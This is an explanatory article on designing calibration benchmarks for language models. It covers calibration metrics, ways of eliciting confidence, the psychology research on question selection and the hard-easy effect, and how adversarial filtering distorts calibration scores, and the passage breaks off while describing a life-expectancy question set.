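# Designing benchmarks to measure the calibration of language models

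## What a calibration benchmark measures

A calibration benchmark uses a set of questions to test whether a language model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Most benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A calibration benchmark also records the probability the model gives that each answer is correct, and compares those probabilities with the model's accuracy. If a model gives a few hundred of its answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them should be correct. Weather forecasters have long checked their forecasts this way, and psychologists have used trivia questions to test people in the same way.

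Accuracy alone leaves out something a user needs. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. If confidence tracks correctness, the errors come with a warning; if it does not, they look like everything else. Developers rarely publish the figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the technical reports of nine recent model families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. (They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.)

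*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2022 papers that later work often starts from. Kadavath and colleagues had a model assess whether a proposed answer was correct. Lin and colleagues showed that further training can teach a model to express useful probability estimates in words.

### Items, confidence and two senses of discrimination

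Each item in a benchmark consists of a test question, its instructions, an answer key (the answer that the benchmark treats as correct) and a grading rule. Changing the instructions, answer key or grading rule can change the result even when the question stays the same. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the scale on which models reported their confidence. Replacing the usual 0–100 scale with 0–20 reduced GPT-5.2's average calibration error over three datasets from 0.08 to 0.05, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Grading can matter as much. Terven and colleagues marked short factual answers by exact match against a list of accepted wordings, and they note that a valid answer missing from the list counts as an error. A model that was rightly confident in such an answer will look overconfident.

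Confidence here means the probability a model gives, in numbers or through its behaviour, that its answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy across a set of answers. One answer given at 80% confidence can't show that the 80% was mistaken, even if the answer is wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

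Exam designers use a similar term, "item discrimination", for how well a single item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each item, one measures discrimination by reading along a row to check whether that model's confidence is higher on the items it got right, and item discrimination by reading down a column to check whether the stronger models got that item right and the weaker ones got it wrong. An item that every model answers correctly has no item discrimination, so a designer who only wants to rank models by accuracy would discard it. The same item is still useful in a calibration benchmark, because a good model should be sure of its answer, and some models are not. From here on, "discrimination" by itself means the property of the model.

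### Four measures

For a benchmark with N items, $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer to item i, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The simplest measure is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)$$

The signed gap is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 9 percentage points. This measure can hide miscalibration because opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half of the items and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a signed gap of zero.

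Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with the cancelling. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and the best possible ECE is zero. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is too sure or too cautious. Michael and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap.

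The Brier score comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Under a squared-error score, an answer given at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q and the model reports c, the expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2$, which equals $(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when c equals q, so reporting the true chance gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

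AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. At 0.5, the confidence is no better than a coin flip at telling them apart. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that halved every number it gave would keep the same AUROC.

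### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 items and each gets 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of which are right. Model C has the same results as B on each half, but it assigns 100% where B assigns 90%, and 80% where B assigns 30%.

| Model | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
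|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Model A's squared error is 0.16 on each of its 60 right answers and 0.36 on each of its 40 wrong ones. These sum to 24 over 100 items, for a Brier score of 0.24. Model B's squared errors sum to 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 15, for a Brier score of 0.15. AUROC compares the confidence of each of the 60 right answers with that of each of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the two tie in 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 75. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or an AUROC of about 0.81. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

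Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but users can only use B's confidence to identify which answers to doubt. If a user has time to check 50 answers, checking the ones that B marked at 30% will catch 35 of its 40 errors. With Model A, the user has to pick 50 at random and will catch about 20. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also uses a constant 60% confidence as an example of calibration without discriminative power. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that any model can bring its ECE to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

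An AUROC of 0.81 is typical of real models. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. That share was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. The exact percentages depend on the simulated distribution of confidence scores, but the simulation shows that a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to reach a low error rate.

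The Brier score reacts to calibration and discrimination at once, and it is possible to take it apart. Group the answers by the confidence the model gave. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers at confidence $p_k$, let $q_k$ be the accuracy among them, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration term} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate term}$$

The calibration term, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, is the weighted average squared gap between confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$. The resolution term, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, is the weighted average squared gap between $q_k$ and the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$. The base-rate term, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on the overall accuracy.

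*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this in two steps. Within one group the expected cost is $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$, by the same algebra as above. Averaged over the groups, the part $q_k(1-q_k)$ equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the group accuracies around the overall accuracy. That spread is the resolution. It is large when the model's different confidence levels mark out groups of answers that really do differ in accuracy. (Much of the literature calls the calibration term "reliability" and the base-rate term "uncertainty".)

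The base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24. Model B's resolution of 0.09 lowers its score to 0.15. Model C has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.13, so it scores 0.28, worse than A. Relabelling C's 100% confidence as 90% and its 80% as 30% would turn it into Model B, but no relabelling would improve A. The split into these terms is exact only if all the answers in a group share one confidence value. With broad bins it is an approximation, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that, for stated confidence, the combined terms differed from the true score by 0.003 to 0.006.

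A worse Brier score does not always mean worse calibration. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. Five of the models did worse than its baseline, a guesser who picks at random with 25% confidence and so scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. But Model A would also have done worse than the guesser, at 0.24, although it is perfectly calibrated and right far more often. The score of the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is evidence of miscalibration. It was 0.367, and the base-rate term can never exceed 0.25, so at least 0.117 of the score must be calibration error.

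### Why ECE depends on the bins

Suppose a model assigns 62% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, then assigns 68% to each of another 50 and gets 25 right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 60% to 70%. Mean confidence there is 65% and accuracy is 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. Twenty bins separate the two groups, which have gaps of 8 and 18 points, and ECE rises to 0.13. ECE was lower with ten bins because underconfidence in the first group partly offset overconfidence in the second. With a single bin for all answers, ECE is always the absolute difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

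Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few answers. If a bin holds ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model, each at 80% confidence, the chance that exactly eight are right is only about 30%. Any other result creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so bins with accuracy above confidence don't cancel out bins with accuracy below it. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that this noise makes the usual ECE estimate positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, which is one reason the number of items in a benchmark matters.

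ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of bins for language models, because they report few distinct confidence values. On the 0–100 scale, Dai and Wang found that the three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of items, and GPT-5.2 most often reported 95. When nearly all reports are 90, 95 or 100, ECE can change a lot depending on whether a bin edge falls between those values. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidence reports gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty equal-width bins, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

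There are several ways to improve the binning used to compute ECE. Michael and colleagues put reports of exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces the bins with a smooth curve. ECEs computed in different ways still aren't comparable, so a benchmark has to use one method throughout and publish it. The Brier score and AUROC are also worth reporting because they need no bins.

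### Four ways to obtain confidence

All the formulas take $c_i$ as given, so a benchmark must first get it from the model. Some systems expose the probabilities they assign to each piece of text, but many commercial ones do not. A benchmark meant for every model therefore has to derive $c_i$ from what the model writes, and there are four common ways to do this.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In Confidence Bench, every question ends with a request for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. This method needs only one reply per item. It assumes that the number is an estimate of the chance of being right rather than a habit of phrasing. The numbers cluster on round values, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. When Gemini 3.1 Pro said 100, it was right 79% of the time. Still, the numbers are informative, with AUROCs between 0.74 and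 0.88 for the six main models in Dai and Wang's study. Other questions may be more informative. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their answers on seven scales over 38 tasks, and ratings of effort and ability often predicted errors better than ratings of confidence did.

Agreement across repeated samples can be used to estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence score. This assumes that a model's answers will vary when it does not know the correct one. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it every time and receive a confidence score of 100%, and Terven and colleagues note that such consistent errors can escape detection. The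 scale is also coarse, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, because five samples can only give multiples of 20%. For free text, the evaluator also needs a rule for when differently worded replies count as the same answer. Even so, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, though it required about ten times as much computation.

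A third way is to let the model abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". An answer then implies confidence above some threshold, and an abstention implies confidence below it. The threshold depends on how the benchmark scores errors, and each item shows only which side of it the model's confidence falls on. The method assumes that models abstain because they are unsure. In Confidence Bench, most of the refusals on questions about the exact words of well-known books had to do with copyright, so it would have been a mistake to read them as low confidence. There is evidence that confidence does drive abstention, but no single measure of confidence captures the whole effect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a recalibrated internal measure in four models. The two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and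 each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. A higher penalty for errors should make a model abstain more often, but it should not change how likely an answer is to be right. Stated confidence should therefore stay the same, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that it did not fall as the penalty rose.

Hedging words ("probably", "I think", "might") are the confidence signal that ordinary readers see most. To use them, an evaluator needs a table that converts words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built one from human ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) had three language models rate sentences from 0 to 100 on their wording alone, with up to 180 ratings for each expression. Both methods assume that raters roughly agree on how much confidence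 "probably" expresses and that the model uses the word as they do. Like Model A, a model that hedges every sentence equally expresses the same confidence in all its claims.

These signals can differ for the same model on the same items, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which one each evaluation tests. A comparison of two sets of questions should use the same signal for both. Otherwise, a difference between the signals would be mistaken for a difference between the questions.

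Every measure described here is computed over a set of items that somebody chose, and that choice can change a model's scores even when the model stays the same. If we remove the 50 items on which Model B gives 90% confidence, it gives 30% confidence on each of the remaining 50 and gets 15 of them right. ECE is still zero, but AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.5 and the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.21. On a benchmark made of only those 50 items, Model B's confidence would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

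## Representative questions and deliberately hard questions

Psychologists argued about how to choose test questions long before anyone measured the calibration of a language model. In the usual experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people, and gave their confidence in each answer on a scale from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence was usually higher than their accuracy. Many researchers attributed this to a flaw in human reasoning, for example a habit of searching memory only for evidence for the answer already chosen.

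Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that the choice of questions could produce the same result. Someone who doesn't know which of two West German cities was larger has to rely on cues, such as whether each city had a football team in the top league. Among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who relies on this cue and reports 91% confidence will be well calibrated over all such pairs.

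Quiz writers, however, like questions with surprising answers, such as "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?", which almost everyone gets wrong. They are unlikely to ask the same question about Berlin and Rome. When a quiz contains too many pairs on which the usual cue fails, accuracy falls, but confidence stays the same because it is based on the cue. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage give the example of people who judge the size of American cities by their airports, which misleads them when they compare Atlanta and Baltimore. A test full of such pairs would make these people look overconfident, while a test full of pairs on which the airport cue gives the right answer would make them look underconfident.

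### The city experiment

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the idea with questions that nobody had picked for being interesting. They listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper was invented before or after 1920.

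| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 city pairs from a random sample | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| 50 selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 |

On average, the overconfidence disappeared on the city pairs, because students' underconfidence at the low end of the scale cancelled out their overconfidence at the high end. When students were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time on the city pairs and 72.4% of the time on the selected questions.

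A second experiment, with 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities, gave a similar but less clear result. On the city pairs, mean confidence was 78.1% and accuracy was 75.3%, but 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident. On the selected questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.4 points. The samples in these experiments are effectively smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because the same cities recur. Each of the 25 cities in the first experiment appeared in 24 pairs, so one city with a surprising population could affect many answers.

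After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were too low by only about one on the selected questions and by about nine on the city pairs. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the students had learned from experience that quizzes are hard and expected the city questions to be as hard as the others, but they didn't use this knowledge when they gave their confidence in a single answer.

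The two sets differed in subject as well as in how the researchers chose them. To rule out subject as the cause, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city pairs, each matched in difficulty to one of the general-knowledge questions. On these pairs, the students were about as overconfident as on the general-knowledge questions.

One objection to this check is that the researchers measured difficulty by how many of these same students had answered correctly, so the matching itself selected on outcomes. It lowered accuracy to about 53%, and confidence would have fallen as much only if the students had been able to tell which pairs they were getting wrong. Any group that can't perfectly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will look overconfident on questions chosen because the group did badly on them. The matched subset therefore shows that selection can create overconfidence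 in a set of questions that had none on average, but not that the general-knowledge questions were selected in this way.

### Selection or difficulty

Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University, independently reached a similar view, and in a 1994 paper he attributed overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items". Like the German group, he found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was close to zero on randomly sampled items. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already objected to the German result in 1992. They pointed out that the random city pairs were much easier than the selected questions (72% accuracy against 53%), and that people were known to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, could explain the result without appealing to selection.

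Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, supported the objection with data from randomly sampled questions. Griffin and Tversky had drawn pairs of American states at random and asked which had the larger population. Mean confidence was 75% and accuracy 68%. When they asked about voting rates and education levels instead, accuracy was close to chance and overconfidence was greater. Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary by Juslin and two co-workers of about 25 data sets, all from random samples. Average confidence across all the data sets was well calibrated. But all five with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty matters more than how the questions are selected.

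They also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of questions, since it is unclear which population of questions makes up a field of knowledge. They preferred natural prediction tasks, where no one selects the items, and pointed to overconfidence in doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of upcoming basketball games. They were right less often about the games, so the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty, should have made them more overconfident about the games. Instead, all three groups of participants were less overconfident about them. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that whoever wrote the general-knowledge questions knew the answers and could have chosen questions with surprising ones, which nobody can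 do with games that haven't been played.

Four years later, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had enough studies to separate the two explanations. They collected 130 samples of two-option general-knowledge questions. They classed a sample as representative only if the study had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random. They classed all the others as selected, so some of these may have been close to representative.

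| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Average size of the gap, sign ignored (points) | 10 | 3 |

Mean confidence was the same in both columns, so the whole difference came from accuracy, as the selection argument predicts. To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues then paired representative samples below 70% accuracy with selected samples of equal accuracy. At an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points in the selected samples and 5 in the representative ones. They concede that this matching can introduce regression effects of its own, but expect these to be small because each data point was a whole study with little measurement error.

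At equal accuracy, random sampling halved overconfidence, so question difficulty can't fully explain it. But 5 points of overconfidence remained on the randomly sampled hard questions, so a designer can't assume that random sampling will eliminate it.

### Noise and the hard-easy effect

Some of the hard-easy effect may come from random noise in the confidence people report, rather than from how they judge their knowledge. In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that such noise can make an unbiased judge look miscalibrated. For example, a person's private confidence might be 65%, 75% or 85%, equally often, and perfectly calibrated at each level. The person then reports a number that is 10 points too low, correct, or 10 points too high, again equally often. Every report of 95% comes from a private confidence of 85%, so those answers are right 85% of the time. Every report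 of 55% comes from a private confidence of 65%, so those answers are right 65% of the time. The person therefore looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

Mean confidence and accuracy are still both 75% in this example. Brenner and colleagues replied that noise can tilt the calibration curve, but the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy doesn't depend on how one plots the data, and the earlier studies had found that difference.

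The reply holds as long as errors can go in both directions, which they can't at the ends of the scale. Someone guessing between two options should report 50%, and on a scale that starts at 50% any error must be upward. If someone is certain and right, any error must be downward. Noise alone then produces overconfidence on hard question sets and underconfidence on easy ones. Language models usually report confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, where the lower limit matters for questions without answer options. If a model has almost no chance of answering such a question correctly, nearly any error in its confidence must be upward.

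Plotting overconfidence against accuracy further distorts the effect, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy and both axes therefore use the same accuracy measurement. If four groups all have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 75%, but chance makes the measured accuracy 70% in two of them and 80% in the others, the first two will appear 5 points overconfident on "hard" questions and the others 5 points underconfident on "easy" ones. Researchers can correct for this by estimating difficulty from one half of the items in a topic and overconfidence from the other half.

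Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, each 10-point drop in accuracy went with 6.3 more points of overconfidence. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced this to 4.1 points, and applying both corrections reduced it to 2.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error was 2.7 points either way, so a moderate hard-easy effect could still be real. They warn that each correction relies on its own assumptions and that the errors may add up.

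One source of the effect would remain even if measurement were perfect. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, a set of questions with unusually low accuracy will not have equally low confidence. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It matters most when a benchmark designer picks questions based on how models performed on them.

### Filtering questions against models

The writers of general-knowledge tests selected surprising questions informally, but benchmark designers often select them by a rule called adversarial filtering, keeping only the items that one or more models answered wrongly. A well-known example is SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single checkable answer. The question writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, saw four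 answers from OpenAI models to every question they drafted. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the process, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these versions with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

The rule made the test hard. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 42.7%. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy was well below the models' stated confidence and concluded that models "consistently overstate their confidence". The plotted results come from questions that at least one model, usually one closely related to GPT-4o, had already answered incorrectly, so they can't show how overconfident the same models were on factual questions in general.

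The filter is unlikely to be the only cause of the overconfidence, though. Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by agreement across 100 answers to each question. By that measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same filtered set. Filtering makes the questions harder under either measure, so it doesn't explain why only one showed overconfidence.

They also checked whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, so the questions were hard for other developers' models too. This is good evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the filter affected every model's calibration equally. The filter removes more of a model's right answers when that model shares more errors with the GPT-4 family.

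Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions, took the approach further. Its organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected questions that those models could already answer. This filter pushes the models' accuracy towards zero, so their ECE is close to their average confidence. A model that reports 80% confidence on every item and gets almost none right will have an ECE of almost 0.8, even if it is well calibrated on the questions its users ask. A large calibration error on such a set shows that the model gave high confidence to wrong answers, but it doesn't measure the model's overconfidence on other questions.

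### How filtering changes the scores

If a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, it is perfectly calibrated on them. A designer who wants a harder test might keep all 200 questions the model got wrong and a random 320 of the 800 it got right. Accuracy on the filtered test is 320/520, or 61.5%, but confidence is still 80%, so a well-calibrated model now looks 18.5 points overconfident.

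In general, if a share $q$ of the answers at some confidence level is right, and the designer keeps a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $s$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy that remains is

$$q' = \frac{rq}{rq+s(1-q)}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, a calibrated model's answers at 50% confidence are right 28.6% of the time, and its answers at 95% are right 88.4% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest in the middle of the scale. If the designer instead kept all 800 right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the benchmark would have 880 items and the model's accuracy would be 90.9%, making the same model look underconfident by almost 11 points.

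AUROC behaves differently, because it doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers there are. If the designer keeps every right answer with the same probability $r$, then the confidences of the remaining right answers have the same distribution as before:

$$\Pr(c \mid \text{right, kept}) = \frac{r \Pr(c \mid \text{right})}{r} = \Pr(c \mid \text{right})$$

The same holds for the wrong answers with $s$ in place of $r$. Both distributions are unchanged, so AUROC is unchanged in expectation, though it will differ a little by chance in any particular filtered set.

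The argument fails if a right answer's chance of being kept also depends on the model's confidence, which is likely in practice. A question that several models answer correctly is often about a well-known fact, and a model will be very confident about it. A filter that removes such questions removes the right answers with the highest confidence, which contribute most to a high AUROC.

It also matters whether the filter uses the answers that the benchmark later scores. In the example with 1,000 answers, it does. SimpleQA's trainers looked at one set of answers, and the evaluation collected new ones. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on 1,000 items, and the designer keeps an item only if the same model fails it at least once in four earlier attempts. Two extreme cases lead to opposite results:

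- The model always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is right every time on 800 items and wrong every time on 200. Only the 200 survive, and accuracy falls to zero.
- The model has an independent 80% chance of success at every attempt on every item. An item survives with probability $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, but new answers to the survivors are still right 80% of the time. The model stays calibrated.

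Real models fall between these cases. The more consistently a model repeats its errors, the more this kind of filter exaggerates its overconfidence. The filter also exaggerates the overconfidence of other models that make the same mistakes.

Model B from the earlier comparison illustrates these effects. It got 45 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 15 of 50 right at 30% confidence. The last row of the table assumes that the model's attempts are independent and that its chance of success on each one equals its confidence.

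| Items kept | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 0 | 0.81 |
| All wrong answers, 40% of right answers | 37.5% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| All wrong answers, 20% of right answers at 90% confidence, all right answers at 30% | 37.5% | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Items failed at least once in four earlier attempts, then answered again | 45% | 0 | 0.73 |

In the second row, filtering spoils calibration but does not change discrimination. In the last row, the model is still calibrated, but discrimination is worse because the filter has removed about two thirds of the items on which the model was justifiably sure. AUROC is therefore safer than ECE on a filtered test only when the filter depends only on whether the answer was right. Designers who report both scores still need to say how they chose the items.

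### Using hard questions without losing the baseline

A calibration benchmark needs wrong answers, and hard questions supply them. A model that gets 98% of 1,000 items right makes only 20 errors, and AUROC compares the right answers with those 20. If the confidence of one wrong answer moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC falls by 0.05. With 400 errors, it would fall by 0.0025. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA partly because older question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for the models of 2024. A random sample of ordinary questions may be even less informative now. When adding hard questions, the designer needs to keep track of what they represent.

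The first step is to define the population of questions. Dhami and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that other psychologists chose their subjects carefully but gave little thought to which tasks they used. In a study published in 1944, he had an experimenter follow a student through her daily life for four weeks, stop her at random moments, and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations that nobody had picked for being interesting.

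For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a random sample of the questions that users ask. The sample could also come from another population, such as all the facts in an encyclopedia or all the questions in a medical exam, and a model may be calibrated on one population but not another. Brenner and colleagues were right that no single population is the correct one, which is a reason to name the population in the benchmark's description and claim calibration only for that population.

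A designer can also look for hard topics instead of hard questions. If a pilot test shows that models do badly on medieval treaties, the designer can draw new questions at random from a list of medieval treaties. The set will be hard, but nobody will have picked a question because a model got it wrong. Juslin and colleagues split their items into two halves for the same reason. Sampling from a hard topic produces fewer errors per question than adversarial filtering does, since some questions on the topic are easy. A designer can also report the gap for each type of question separately, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does for several of its models, so that one hard category doesn't determine the overall result.

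If the designer does filter by results, the benchmark should also include a random subset of the unfiltered questions. This subset can be small. With 300 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.3 points, so an artificial gap of 18.5 points would be obvious. The random subset gives an estimate of calibration for the whole population, and the hard subset gives enough errors to study. Results for the two should be published separately, because a single ECE for the mixture would depend on its proportions.

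The remaining option is to reweight the items. If the designer kept a random 40% of the right answers, each of them stands for 2.5 answers in the original set. The 320 right answers then count as 800, the 200 wrong ones count as 200, and accuracy returns to 80%. Reweighting requires a record of each item's probability of entering the test. It also makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate it. It can't restore a kind of question that the filter always removed. SimpleQA's trainers discarded every draft question for which all four model answers were right, so the set contains no questions that the GPT-4 models reliably got right. To make reweighting possible, a designer has to keep a random share of the questions that fail the filter, even if it is only one in ten.

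## Questions whose true probability is known

Even in a carefully sampled question set, each answer is either right or wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence could easily get anywhere from 72 to 88 right, so an evaluator needs many answers to detect a small error in confidence. Items with a known chance of success avoid this problem. If a model gives 80% confidence to a guess that has a 50% chance of being right, it is 30 points overconfident on that item, and the evaluator can measure this without knowing the outcome.

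If an answer's true probability of being right is $p$, the expected Brier penalty for a reported confidence $c$ is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term comes from chance, so an evaluator who knows $p$ can ignore it and calculate the calibration term, $(c-p)^2$, for every item without using bins.

A designer who knows the probabilities can also change an item's difficulty without changing its subject. Psychologists studying the hard-easy effect often had to compare questions on different topics, and they inferred difficulty from the same answers they used to measure overconfidence. Multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer also have a known chance of success, such as 25% with four options, but that chance never varies.

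### Guessing an age at death

LifeEval, a question set created by Michael and colleagues, uses life expectancy to vary the difficulty. In a typical item, the model is told that an American man has lived at least 25 years. It guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the true age. The 808 items differ in the person's sex, the current age and the radius around the guess, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

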